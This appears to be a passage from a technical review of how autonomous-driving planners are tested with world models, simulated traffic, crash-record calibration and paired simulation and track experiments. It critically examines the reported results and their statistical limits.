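No other group appears to have repeated the crash-scene test, but *AD-R1* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar problem in models that predict a three-dimensional grid of occupied space instead of video. When the researchers gave these models a path towards a pedestrian, the pedestrian might vanish from the prediction, and when the path crossed a lawn, the grass might turn into road.

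Yan and colleagues tested the models on 450 synthetic failures, including collisions and departures from the road. Their main measure was the overlap between predicted and reference objects around the ego vehicle's path. Two existing models, DOME and I²-World, scored 14.2% and 21.4%, while a model the team had trained partly on synthetic failures scored 45.9%. Compared with I²-World, the new model more than doubled the overlap near the path, where a collision would occur, but raised it by only about 30% across the whole scene.

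The reference outcomes are less reliable than crash recordings. Yan and colleagues made them by moving the ego vehicle through a recorded scene while everything else stayed on its original course, as in log replay, so even a car that has just been hit continues along its recorded path. The new model was trained on failures produced the same way, which gave it an advantage in the test.

Their experiment also shows how a learned model's optimism can harm a planner. A planner called DiffusionDrive scored 88.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM. Further training that used I²-World to evaluate its planned paths lowered the score to 85.3. Adding synthetic failures to I²-World's training raised the score to 89.1, and the remaining improvements raised it to 89.8. The initial drop is what model exploitation would be expected to cause, and it was measured outside the learned model, although NAVSIM is itself a simulation.

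The supplement to the published version, *AD-R1* (2026), reports results for different shares of synthetic failure data. Raising the share from 20% to 50% barely changed the overlap near the path, from 45.9% to 46.1%, but lowered the overlap across the whole scene from 40.2% to 38.5% and the planner's score from 89.8 to 87.4. The Wisconsin group's crash share of 41% is closer to 50% than to 20%, and their preprint reports no results for other shares. Real accident videos may cause less harm than simplified synthetic ones, but nobody has compared the two directly.

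### Asking what would have happened instead

Developers also use video models to replay a recorded event with a different action. For example, if a car braked when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van, they may want to know what would have happened if the car had kept going. Even a model with accurate transition probabilities can give the wrong answer, because the images from before the pedestrian appeared do not show that she is behind the van.

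Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, describe the difference as

$$p(Y\mid H,a')\quad\text{versus}\quad p(Y_{a'}\mid H,F)$$

where $H$ is the recording before the action changes, $a'$ is the new action, $Y$ is the video that follows, and $F$ is what the camera recorded next. The usual procedure computes the first probability, the chance of each future given only the earlier images. To answer the developers' question, the model also needs the rest of the recording, which shows that the pedestrian was behind the van.

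To test this, the researchers ran scenes in CARLA with the recorded action and then with a new one. They also ran a version in which the event, such as a car emerging from a side street, never happened. They scored each generated video on a scale from 0 (resembling the version without the event) to 1 (resembling the correct outcome). For cars emerging from side streets, Vista scored 0.29 and another model, DrivingWorld, scored 0.25. Over all 186 cases, Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31.

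Zhang and colleagues then moved the relevant parts of the recorded images into the new camera position and used the models to generate the rest. This raised the overall scores to 0.70 and 0.67. Nearly all of the gain came from the recorded images, since moving them without generating the rest gave 0.68 and 0.67. The method works for about a second, before other people have time to react, because it can place the pedestrian correctly in the new view but cannot predict whether she will freeze when the car keeps coming.

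When the input video shows only an empty side street, it is reasonable for the model to predict that the street will stay empty, so missing cars in this test are not evidence of survivorship bias. In the Wisconsin group's crash test, by contrast, the prediction started half a second before impact, when the danger was usually visible.

### Can broad video training fill the gap?

In its February 2026 announcement of the Waymo World Model, Waymo argues instead that most driving simulators are limited because they learn only from their developers' own road data. It says its own model can also draw on a very large and varied collection of general videos because it builds on Genie 3.

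The argument is reasonable for appearance and basic motion. A model can learn what floodwater looks like or how an elephant walks without recordings from a Waymo car. General video may also contain many crashes, which would reduce the shortage of examples that end badly. But people often share videos because something dramatic happened, so the collection could instead make crashes look too common. Either way, we still wouldn't know how often a pedestrian in front of a braking car freezes.

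The Wisconsin group's model also began with a general video generator, but the group did not report how often it would have generated crashes after training on routine driving alone, so their results do not settle the question. Vista and GEM are older than Waymo's model, which may not fail in the same ways.

Waymo also says engineers can use the model to ask whether its car could safely have driven on instead of giving way. Zhang and colleagues cite this claim as an example of the counterfactual use they question, although they did not test Waymo's model. If engineers specify what the other road users do, the model may show the event convincingly, but it is not predicting how those road users would behave.

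The announcement gave no accuracy figures, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios its cars* noted, and Waymo does not appear to have published any as of early October 2026. Realistic demonstration clips cannot replace such figures, since Zeng and Dong warn that better visual quality does not necessarily lead to safer driving in closed-loop tests. If no Waymo car has met a tornado, there is no recording to compare with the generated video, but Waymo could test the model on real crashes kept out of the training data.

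## Tests of learned road users in traffic simulation

Many video models take the movements of other road users as an input, so another program has to determine whether a pedestrian waits or the car behind brakes. Errors in that program can raise or lower the crash count. If the tested planner brakes hard beside a parked van and the simulated driver behind does not react, the test records a rear-end collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. If simulated drivers always react at once and keep a safe gap, the test will record no rear-end collisions even for a planner that often brakes for no reason, although on a real road somebody would eventually hit it.

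### Replacing log replay with reactive traffic

Under log replay, the driver behind the tested car never reacts to it. In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) at the ride-hailing company Lyft scored the same planner with replayed traffic and with learned traffic to see how much this matters. To produce the learned traffic, they trained a network on 1,000 hours of traffic recorded by 20 automated vehicles. For each road user separately, the network takes an overhead picture of the surroundings and predicts the steering and speed for the next step. The planner was based on ChauffeurNet, which learns by imitating human drivers.

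| Type of error | Count with log replay | Count with SimNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rear collision | 60 | 2 |
| Side collision | 4 | 9 |
| Front collision | 2 | 2 |
| Passiveness, such as not starting at a green light | 32 | 124 |

The researchers reviewed the failures and found that some of the 60 rear collisions were false. The planner had driven slightly slower than the recorded car, and the replayed car behind had run into it. Others came from a real fault, the planner's failure to start at a green light. With SimNet, the car behind stops too, so the same fault counts as passiveness rather than a rear collision.

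This reclassification accounts for at most 58 of the 92 extra cases of passiveness. One failure was that the planner would not start at a junction while the vehicles around it stood still, because it had learned to treat their movement as a cue to go. In log replay, the neighbouring cars pull away on schedule whatever the ego vehicle does, so the planner always gets this cue and the fault does not appear.

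Reactive traffic therefore exposed a fault that replay could not, but the count of 124 may be inaccurate. SimNet also learned by imitation, and Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that it has the same fault. At a simulated junction, every car may be waiting for another to move, while real drivers would have pulled away and prompted the planner to move. The planner could then look more passive than it would be on the road.

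The researchers also placed a stationary car in front of a moving one to check whether the moving car stopped. It stopped without a collision in 97% of 960 scenes and crashed in about 29 where it should not have. Training on 1,000 hours of recordings instead of 100 reduced the average position error after five seconds from 3.19 to 2.99 metres, but the success rate stayed at 97%. If a planner made a thousand stops under similar conditions, a 3% failure rate would add about 30 false collisions, which could easily exceed the difference between two good planners.

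Log replay has a position error of zero in this comparison because all road users, including the ego vehicle, followed their recorded paths. But its success rate in the stationary-car test is also zero. A simulator in which no road user reacts can therefore get a perfect score on a measure of how closely traffic matches a recording.

### Taking the ego vehicle out of the model's control

Learned traffic models usually simulate every vehicle in a scene, including the ego vehicle. To test a planner, developers must give it control of the ego vehicle and leave the other vehicles to the model. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) measures how well three models perform after this change.

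The study used 4,393 scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset. In one set of rollouts, the model controlled every road user, including the ego vehicle. In the other, the ego vehicle repeated its recorded path and the model controlled everyone else. Because the ego vehicle moved exactly as it had on the road, the recording showed how the people around it had responded to that motion, and the researchers used it as the standard for both sets.

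For each scene $i$, they calculated the change in realism

$$\Delta_i=\mathcal M_i-\hat{\mathcal M}_i$$

where $\mathcal M_i$ is the realism score with the model in full control and $\hat{\mathcal M}_i$ is the score with the ego vehicle on its recorded path. They calculated it twice, once with the ego vehicle included in the scores and once without it. If either value exceeded 0.05, they counted the simulation as confused. This threshold was the gap between TrafficBots V1.5, one of the three models, and the leading entry in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge at the time.

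| Traffic model | Realism score | Scenes in which the simulation was confused |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP had a better realism score than TrafficBots, but an outside driver confused it about twice as often. The results therefore show that a realism score is an unreliable guide to robustness, though they cover only three models. They do not show that realism and robustness conflict, because SMART had the best realism score and was hardly affected.

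In one TrafficBots scene, the ego vehicle approaches a junction as the light turns yellow. In the recording, it stops. When the model controls both vehicles, the ego vehicle drives through without slowing and the car behind follows. When the ego vehicle instead repeats its recorded stop, the car behind does not react and runs into it. Schofield and colleagues point out that a policy trained to avoid collisions in such a simulator would have an incentive not to stop at junctions. If a planner under test stopped correctly in this scene, the same error would cause a crash.

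### Unfamiliar behaviour and closed-loop training

The difference between the models appears to come from their training. TrafficBots and GUMP were trained in closed loop, simulating whole scenes and continuing from their own predictions. This exposes a model to its own errors, which would otherwise build up over a rollout. But the ego vehicle in those scenes always moved as the model predicted, so the model got little training with an ego vehicle that moved differently.

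SMART was trained in open loop to predict each next movement from recorded ones, so its predictions did not control any of the vehicles in its training data. Schofield and colleagues say this is why SMART was so robust.

A situation is *out of distribution* for a model if it differs from those in the model's training. For a model trained in closed loop, even a human driver's ordinary stop at a yellow light can be out of distribution. To reduce the problem, Schofield and colleagues trained TrafficBots with *control dropout*, which makes randomly chosen road users follow their recorded paths. When each road user had a 10% chance of being chosen, the share of confused scenes fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, while the realism score barely changed, from 0.662 to 0.655.

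All these tests used paths that a human driver had taken. A new planner might stop beside an empty van or creep into a junction in a way no recorded driver did. SMART's 0.6% is weak evidence of how simulated traffic would respond to that, since its training data also consisted of people responding to people. Researchers also couldn't score such a test the same way, because no recording would show the right response.

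### What realism benchmarks leave out

The Waymo challenge compares simulated traffic with recordings on nine properties, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road. This is a reasonable way to judge whether traffic looks natural, but testing a new planner has other requirements.

When one model drives every car, the cars can avoid each other because their predicted movements fit together, even if none of them would respond to a car the model does not drive. The combined score also does not separate the model's errors in driving the ego vehicle from its errors in driving the traffic. Either can cause a collision, but only the traffic errors matter once a planner drives the ego vehicle.

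The challenge also scores only some of the road users in a scene and sometimes leaves out ones that influenced the ego vehicle. Schofield and colleagues used an existing set of labels to identify the influential road users. Putting the ego vehicle on its recorded path changed the realism of TrafficBots by an average of 0.042 for these road users, compared with 0.025 for those the challenge scores. Evaluating both groups together raised the share of confused scenes from 16.7% to 24.8%. An average can give the same weight to the car directly behind the ego vehicle as to a car turning off at the far end of the street, even though the nearer car matters more to a safety test.

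Rare crashes barely affect the score, just as they barely affect a model's training loss. On recordings that ended safely, a traffic model that never produces a crash even scores very slightly better than one with the correct crash probability.

The same planner can have different collision rates under different traffic models. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ran one planner for eight seconds in difficult nuPlan scenes, with different models controlling the surrounding vehicles.

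| Surrounding traffic | Collisions with the ego vehicle | Collisions among other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 1.53% | 0.40% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 2.33% | 0.17% |
| Learned, without updates during the run | 8.92% | 0.68% |
| Learned, reactive (Nexus) | 1.75% | 0.42% |
| Learned, reactive (nuPlan-R) | 1.45% | 0.44% |

The Intelligent Driver Model, the standard car-following formula, produced the fewest collisions among other vehicles but more collisions with the ego vehicle than log replay did. Peng and colleagues explain that it reacts only to the vehicle directly ahead, so it responds late to a car approaching from the side. Simulated drivers can therefore avoid collisions too reliably in a queue yet respond too late at a junction.

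The distribution of times to collision in nuPlan-R's traffic was much closer to the recordings than the distribution under the Intelligent Driver Model. This makes nuPlan-R's rate of 1.45% more credible than the Intelligent Driver Model's 2.33%, but it doesn't establish the true rate, since nobody drove this planner through these scenes on a road. Log replay gave a rate close to nuPlan-R's, but this doesn't confirm it either, because replayed traffic cannot respond to the planner. To save computing time, nuPlan-R also simulates reactions only for the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle and replays the others, so a replayed car can still cause a false crash.

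Even the replayed recordings show collisions among other vehicles at a rate of 0.40%. Real traffic crashes far less often than that in eight seconds, so most of these collisions are probably measurement errors, such as overlaps between estimated vehicle outlines. The benchmark can still identify a planner that drives badly, but it has too much noise to measure a realistic crash rate.

### No crashes in one environment and 276 in another

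Instead of matching individual recordings, traffic engineers have tried to build *naturalistic driving environments*, in which simulated drivers are meant to choose each action about as often as real drivers do in the same position. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes one built for a three-lane motorway from about 8,200 hours of recorded driving.

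The researchers counted how often drivers took each of 33 actions: changing lanes to the left or right, or choosing one of 31 levels of acceleration. The counts depended on conditions such as the driver's speed and the distance to the car ahead. When they simulated traffic with these frequencies, small errors built up until the speeds differed substantially from the recorded ones.

To correct this, they treated the state of a vehicle as a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. If $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities, the long-run share of time $\pi$ that vehicles spend in each state satisfies

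$$\pi^{T}P=\pi^{T}$$

The researchers looked for the smallest change to the action frequencies that would make $\pi$ match the recorded distribution. They measured the remaining mismatch by Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For speed, the distance fell from 0.786 to 0.147, compared with 0.755 for the Intelligent Driver Model in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator.

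A simple automated vehicle then completed five million 400-metre test runs in each environment, or about 1.2 million miles in each. SUMO produced no crashes, while the naturalistic environment produced 276, about one every 4,500 miles.

The vehicle had no crashes in five million SUMO runs, but Yan and colleagues note that SUMO's traffic models are designed for accident-free driving, so the result does not show that the vehicle was safe. If the runs were a fair sample of real driving, they would put the crash probability below about one in 1.7 million per run, at 95% confidence, but because of that design, this limit does not apply to real roads. The tested vehicle also used the Intelligent Driver Model to follow other cars, so in SUMO it drove among vehicles that followed nearly the same rules.

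The 276 crashes are more informative because they show that the environment can produce dangerous situations. The rate could still be wrong, even though the standard error of the count is only about 6%. An environment can match the usual distribution of speeds and still misrepresent how people behave in the last second before an impact.

Several simplifications could raise the count. Simulated drivers cannot brake harder than 4 m/s², although a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7 allows nearly 7 m/s². At 30 m/s, a speed near the middle of the simulated range, this limit lengthens the stopping distance from about 66 to 113 metres. Simulated drivers also keep a constant speed throughout a one-second lane change, even if the gap closes.

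Other choices could lower the simulated crash rate. Where the recordings contained no data, Yan and colleagues used standard models of car following and lane changing, which are meant to avoid crashes. When they smoothed the recorded frequencies, they left out states that lead to an inevitable crash. Nobody knows whether the upward and downward effects cancel, so the real rate could be above or below one crash in 4,500 miles.

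### Calibrating simulated drivers to crash records

Researchers can use crash records to check the frequency of dangerous events directly. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used them to calibrate the traffic in their Driving Intelligence Test, which estimates how often an automated vehicle crashes over whole trips. The simulated streets reproduce Mcity, a test facility at the University of Michigan with six signal-controlled junctions and three roundabouts.

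The simulated drivers normally follow standard traffic models. Because drivers that follow these models rarely crash, the simulation adds human error. At each step, a driver has a small chance of overlooking something nearby, such as another vehicle or a traffic light, for a certain time. A driver who overlooks a car in a roundabout may pull out in front of it, and one who overlooks a red light may drive through it.

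The methodology paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describes how they set these probabilities. For each crash type $k$, such as rear-end or head-on, the predicted frequency is

$$\hat R_k=\sum_i A_{k,i}\,I_i$$

Here $A_{k,i}$ is the contribution of human error $i$ to that crash type, and $I_i$ is the factor by which the researchers scale the probability of the error. They choose the factors that minimise the total absolute difference between the predicted frequencies and the recorded ones:

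$$\min_{I}\ \sum_k\left|\hat R_k-R_k\right|,\qquad 0.5<I_i<2$$

The formula assumes that the crash rate is proportional to the frequency of each error. If drivers overlook others twice as often, crashes from that cause should double. This is reasonable when one mistake is enough to cause a crash. But suppose a crash happens only when two drivers overlook each other, and each does so independently 1% of the time. Doubling both probabilities to 2% quadruples the crash probability, from one in 10,000 to four in 10,000.

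Liu and colleagues acknowledge that proportionality holds only for small changes, so they limit each adjustment to a factor between one half and two, run the simulation again, and recalibrate with the new crash counts. Repeating this can correct the predicted totals even if the relationship is curved, but it cannot show that the chosen mixture of errors is right, since several mixtures may produce the same number of crashes of each type.

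After calibration, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016–2021. The shares of crash types and locations were also close to those in Ann Arbor, where Mcity is located. Because Liu and colleagues had used the same state crash records to set the error probabilities, this agreement mainly shows that the calibration worked. They say it confirms the fidelity of the environment, but a stronger test would be to calibrate the simulated drivers on some roads and predict the crashes on others.

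The records are also incomplete. If Michigan's police failed to record 35% of all crashes, a share within the range that Li and colleagues report for minor crashes, the true rate would be about 4.6 crashes per million miles. The 2% difference between the simulated and recorded crash rates is small compared with that uncertainty. Mcity also packs many junctions into one facility, so even perfectly realistic drivers might not crash there at the state's average rate.

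The researchers used the calibrated traffic to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. To obtain enough crashes, they made dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and reweighted the results. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same estimate.

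The test also revealed a fault in Autoware. When another car slightly encroached on its path in a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new route and then got stuck. The Autoware team fixed the fault after receiving the report. A simulator can reveal such a fault even if its crash rates and the frequency of the situation are wrong, because it only has to produce the situation once.

However, Liu and colleagues' crash estimate excludes laps on which the system behaved abnormally, for example by getting stuck. On a real road, a car that stops in a roundabout without warning could cause a rear-end collision, so the estimate leaves out one way this fault could hurt somebody.

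### Whether human crash totals validate responses to an automated vehicle

Liu and colleagues used crash records of human driving, which cannot show how people respond to an automated vehicle that drives differently. Two traffic models can match every total in these records and still make different predictions about such a vehicle.

As an invented example, suppose human drivers brake for no visible reason once every 10,000 miles, while an automated vehicle does so once every 100 miles. The driver behind crashes in three of every 1,000 such events in traffic model A and in three of every 10,000 in model B. The developers adjust other causes of rear-end crashes so that, for human drivers, both models produce three crashes per million miles and the same mix of crash types.

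For human drivers, unexplained braking contributes 0.3 crashes per million miles in model A and 0.03 in model B. For the automated vehicle, it contributes 30 in model A and 3 in model B. If everything else stays the same, the automated vehicle's total is about 33 crashes per million miles in model A and 6 in model B. Developers could not use human crash totals to choose between these two estimates, even though one is more than five times the other.

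The Driving Intelligence Test may be closer to model B. Unless a simulated driver overlooks the car ahead, it follows the Intelligent Driver Model, which adjusts to that car at once. Real drivers can pay attention and still crash because they did not expect the car ahead to brake and reacted too late. If the simulation lacks such crashes, calibration may compensate by making drivers overlook things more often. The total number of crashes would then be right, but the simulation would understate the danger of unexpected braking.

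The opposite error is possible in a roundabout. Liu and colleagues observed that Autoware kept going when it had right of way, even when another driver showed no sign of stopping, and several crashes followed. A real driver who had overlooked Autoware might notice it at the last moment and brake. If simulated drivers remain unaware for too long, some of these crashes would not have happened with real drivers. People who recognise an automated vehicle might also treat it differently, for instance by pulling out in front of it more readily if they expect it to give way.

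These doubts hardly affect the main conclusion about Autoware. Even if the traffic model exaggerated Autoware's crash rate tenfold, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as human drivers. But the same error would make the test useless for deciding whether a much better system was 20% safer or 20% more dangerous than a human driver.

Liu and colleagues identify two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality, the realism of simulated human behaviour and that of simulated sensor data, and suggest that world models could help. A model trained on more traffic data could replace crude rules about inattention with a wider range of observed reactions. But unless its training data show people responding to vehicles that drive like the one under test, it would have to extrapolate those responses from how people respond to each other.

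## The same test run in simulation and on a real vehicle

The most direct way to check a simulated score is a *paired test*, in which researchers run the same planner through the same situation in the simulator and on a physical vehicle, then compare the outcomes. The vehicle supplies the true result, so the comparison doesn't need a second simulator to represent reality or crash records of human drivers.

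A difference between the simulated and real outcomes can have several causes. The transition model may mispredict how the car or other road users move. Simulated camera images or lidar readings may differ from real ones. The car's steering may respond late, or its computer may run the planner at a different speed than in simulation. Two runs on the same car can also differ even when nobody has changed anything. A paired test measures only the combined effect of these causes. To isolate the transition model's share, researchers have to repeat runs and replace simulated components with real ones one at a time.

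### A pedestrian crossing on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early track study of this kind. The team used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, at a test site in Concord, California, and built a detailed digital copy of the site from lidar scans and photographs. They wrote the simulator by hand, so the results don't include any errors that a learned transition model would add.

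In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied when she starts, how far she walks before hesitating and how long she hesitates. They simulated 1,294 combinations and counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre. About 2% of the simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers then repeated seven of the combinations on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

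| Result in simulation | Simulated minimum distance | Minimum distance in each track run |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m |
| Unsafe | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m |
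| Clearly safe | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m |
| Clearly safe | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m |

Of the eight track runs of tests that had failed in simulation, five were unsafe, including one that ended in a collision. Only one of the 15 track runs of the other tests was unsafe. In that run, the vehicle came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

Eight runs are too few to estimate precisely how often a simulated failure carries over to the track. Five of the eight failures carried over, and the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 24–91%. Of the 15 tests that were safe in simulation, one was unsafe on the track, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 32%.

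The results suggest that simulation can help distinguish dangerous tests from safer ones. If the runs predicted to fail were no more dangerous than the others, there would be less than a 1% chance that at least five of the six unsafe runs would be among the eight predicted failures. But this calculation treats repeated runs of the same test as independent. If we count tests instead of runs, three of the seven tests had an unsafe run, including both that failed in simulation. Three tests picked at random would include those two one time in seven.

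Setting up the test took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day. To show with 95% confidence that a planner fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, which would take about 60 full days at that pace.

Variation between runs also makes it hard to measure the simulator's error. In the test with five track runs, the average minimum distance was 8.5 metres, compared with 4.78 metres in simulation. But the track runs varied so much that the 95% interval for their true average is about 3.6–13.3 metres, which includes the simulated value. Some of this variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

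To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues worked out how the dummy had moved in four track runs and used that movement to simulate each run five more times. They compared the car's paths on a scale where a mismatch of one metre or one second counts as 1. At the worst point, the real and simulated paths differed by about 5–11, while repeated simulations differed from each other by about 1–4. Some of the larger gap between real and simulated paths could still be variation on the track, since the researchers did not repeat the real runs under identical conditions.

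Matching outcomes can also have different causes. The researchers attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, because Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the remaining run, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. If the simulated car failed the same test because of a planning fault, developers could fix that fault and still have a car that sometimes fails to detect the pedestrian.

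### Separating errors in motion from errors in images

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares pure simulation, fully real driving and two hybrids that mix simulated and real components. The tests used a small model car on indoor tracks with stationary obstacles. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, the real car moves but its software receives simulated sensor data. In *mixed reality* testing, the software receives real sensor data with simulated obstacles inserted.

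The researchers tested an end-to-end network, trained on camera recordings from the first room, and a modular system that detects obstacles by lidar and plans a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| System and course | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either system, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
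| End-to-end, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation made the end-to-end system look more dangerous than it was on the harder course and safer than it was in the new room. Developers therefore could not correct for these errors by adjusting all the simulated results in the same direction.

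The hybrids help explain the errors. The simulated car travelled about 30% too far under the same throttle commands, and its turning radius on left turns was 45% too small. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of these motion errors, but the end-to-end system still failed every run on the harder course. It succeeded once it received real images, so the simulated images were probably the cause. In the modular system, the researchers bypassed lidar detection and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, which suggests that the simulator had not reproduced the detection errors.

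There were again few runs. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, a split as uneven as none of eight against four of eight would occur about 8% of the time. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that the small car, simple tracks and imperfect graphics may have widened the gap, although they expect similar problems with full-size vehicles.

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), an earlier study with the same type of car, found that the direction of the error depended on how the images had been altered. Corrupted images caused more frequent and more severe failures on the real car than in simulation. Adversarial images, which are altered specifically to mislead a network, caused more failures in simulation than on the real car. The networks' steering predictions were statistically indistinguishable in the two settings, but the car's position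 on the road sometimes differed.

### Low error on recorded driving

Real tests are expensive, so developers often rely on open-loop scores, which compare a planner's output with the human driver's. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) shows how misleading these scores can be. The paper, from comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance software openpilot, compares three steering policies. One learned only by imitating recorded driving, one trained in a simulator that shifts recorded images to a new viewpoint, and one trained in a learned world model.

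| How the policy trained | Error on recorded driving | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane-change tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On recorded driving only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| With shifted images | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| In the world model | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The policy with the lowest error on recorded driving did by far the worst in the closed-loop tests, which the researchers ran in MetaDrive. Small errors accumulate in a closed loop. At 20 metres per second, a car that points half a degree off course drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres every second. Unless the policy steers back, the car is almost 90 centimetres off course after five seconds, a drift that an open-loop test never shows. A policy trained only on good driving has few examples of such corrections to learn from.

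comma.ai also released both simulator-trained policies to a group of 500 users for about two months. They made 47,047 trips with the policy trained on shifted images and 40,026 with the one trained in the world model, and had the software switched on for 48% and 52% of the distance. A policy can therefore learn to steer a real car in an imperfect world model. (When the researchers told this model to move the car half a metre sideways, its videos showed a smaller movement.)

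The road trips are weak evidence about rare situations because they were mostly ordinary driving. Drivers supervised the software and could take over when a situation looked difficult, and a conventional cruise control handled the speed. Goff and colleagues report how much people used the software but not how often they crashed or had to intervene. They also give no road results for the policy that failed in MetaDrive, so the study does not show whether that policy would also fail on a real vehicle.

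*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared error on recorded data with closed-loop driving for 82 versions of a driving network. The researchers drove each version in the CARLA simulator on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. Two error measures that had done well in earlier research correlated with this score at only 0.22 and 0.56. The researchers attribute this partly to recordings being almost entirely uneventful.

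They propose giving more weight to errors on inputs where the network is uncertain:

$$\text{UWE}=\sum_{j}\beta_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[u^{c}L_j\big]$$

Each $L_j$ is an error measure, such as the squared difference between the network's steering and the driver's. The uncertainty $u$ is the variance of repeated predictions with dropout, as in Henaff and colleagues' work, and $\beta_j$ and $c$ set the weights. The correlation with the driving score rose to 0.69, from 0.61 for the best earlier measure. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers estimated uncertainty from several separate networks instead of dropout.

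A correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in driving scores unexplained. The correlation may also be lower among good planners, since the 82 versions included partly trained networks and networks with up to 30% of their units randomly switched off. Telling a weak network from a good one is easier than ranking two good ones. Like Henaff and colleagues' penalty, the measure misses errors that the network makes with confidence.

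Aich and colleagues also tested small physical vehicles. On short courses with traffic lights and moving toys, the uncertainty-weighted error correlated most strongly with driving performance. But on longer outdoor routes, an ordinary error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better.

### Agreement between two simulators

Most of these correlations compare one artificial test with another. The same is true of a large validation study of NAVSIM v2, the second version of the NAVSIM benchmark, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. The benchmark is meant to approximate closed-loop simulation at lower cost. A planner first plans four seconds of driving from a real recording. It then plans again from several situations that the researchers prepared in advance, around the place the human driver had reached after four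 seconds. The final score is

$$s=s_1\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_{2,i}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $s_1$ is the score for the first plan and $s_{2,i}$ is the score from prepared starting point $x_i$. The weight $w_i$ is largest for starting points near $\hat x$, where the planner's own first plan ended, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls with distance.

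Across 83 planners, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for scoring the first plan alone. The score required about 13 plans per scene instead of 80. Developers can use it to predict a nuPlan result from fewer plans, but the correlation does not show that the nuPlan result is right. Cao and colleagues say they do not claim any correlation with real-world driving.

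The two simulators also share some errors. NAVSIM v2 and nuPlan's reactive mode both move surrounding vehicles with the Intelligent Driver Model, so that model's errors can push both scores in the same direction without making them disagree. The 83 planners received the true positions of other road users, so the comparison did not test NAVSIM v2's generated images. In a separate test, one camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on generated images of the same scenes.

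Suppose that $a$ is the correlation between NAVSIM v2 and nuPlan, and $b$ is the correlation between nuPlan and performance on the road. Across the same planners, NAVSIM v2's correlation with road performance could then be as low as

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Nobody has measured $b$. If $b$ were 0.7, then with $a=0.89$ the lower limit would be about 0.30. If $b$ were below about 0.46, the lower limit would be negative, so planners with better NAVSIM v2 scores might drive worse.

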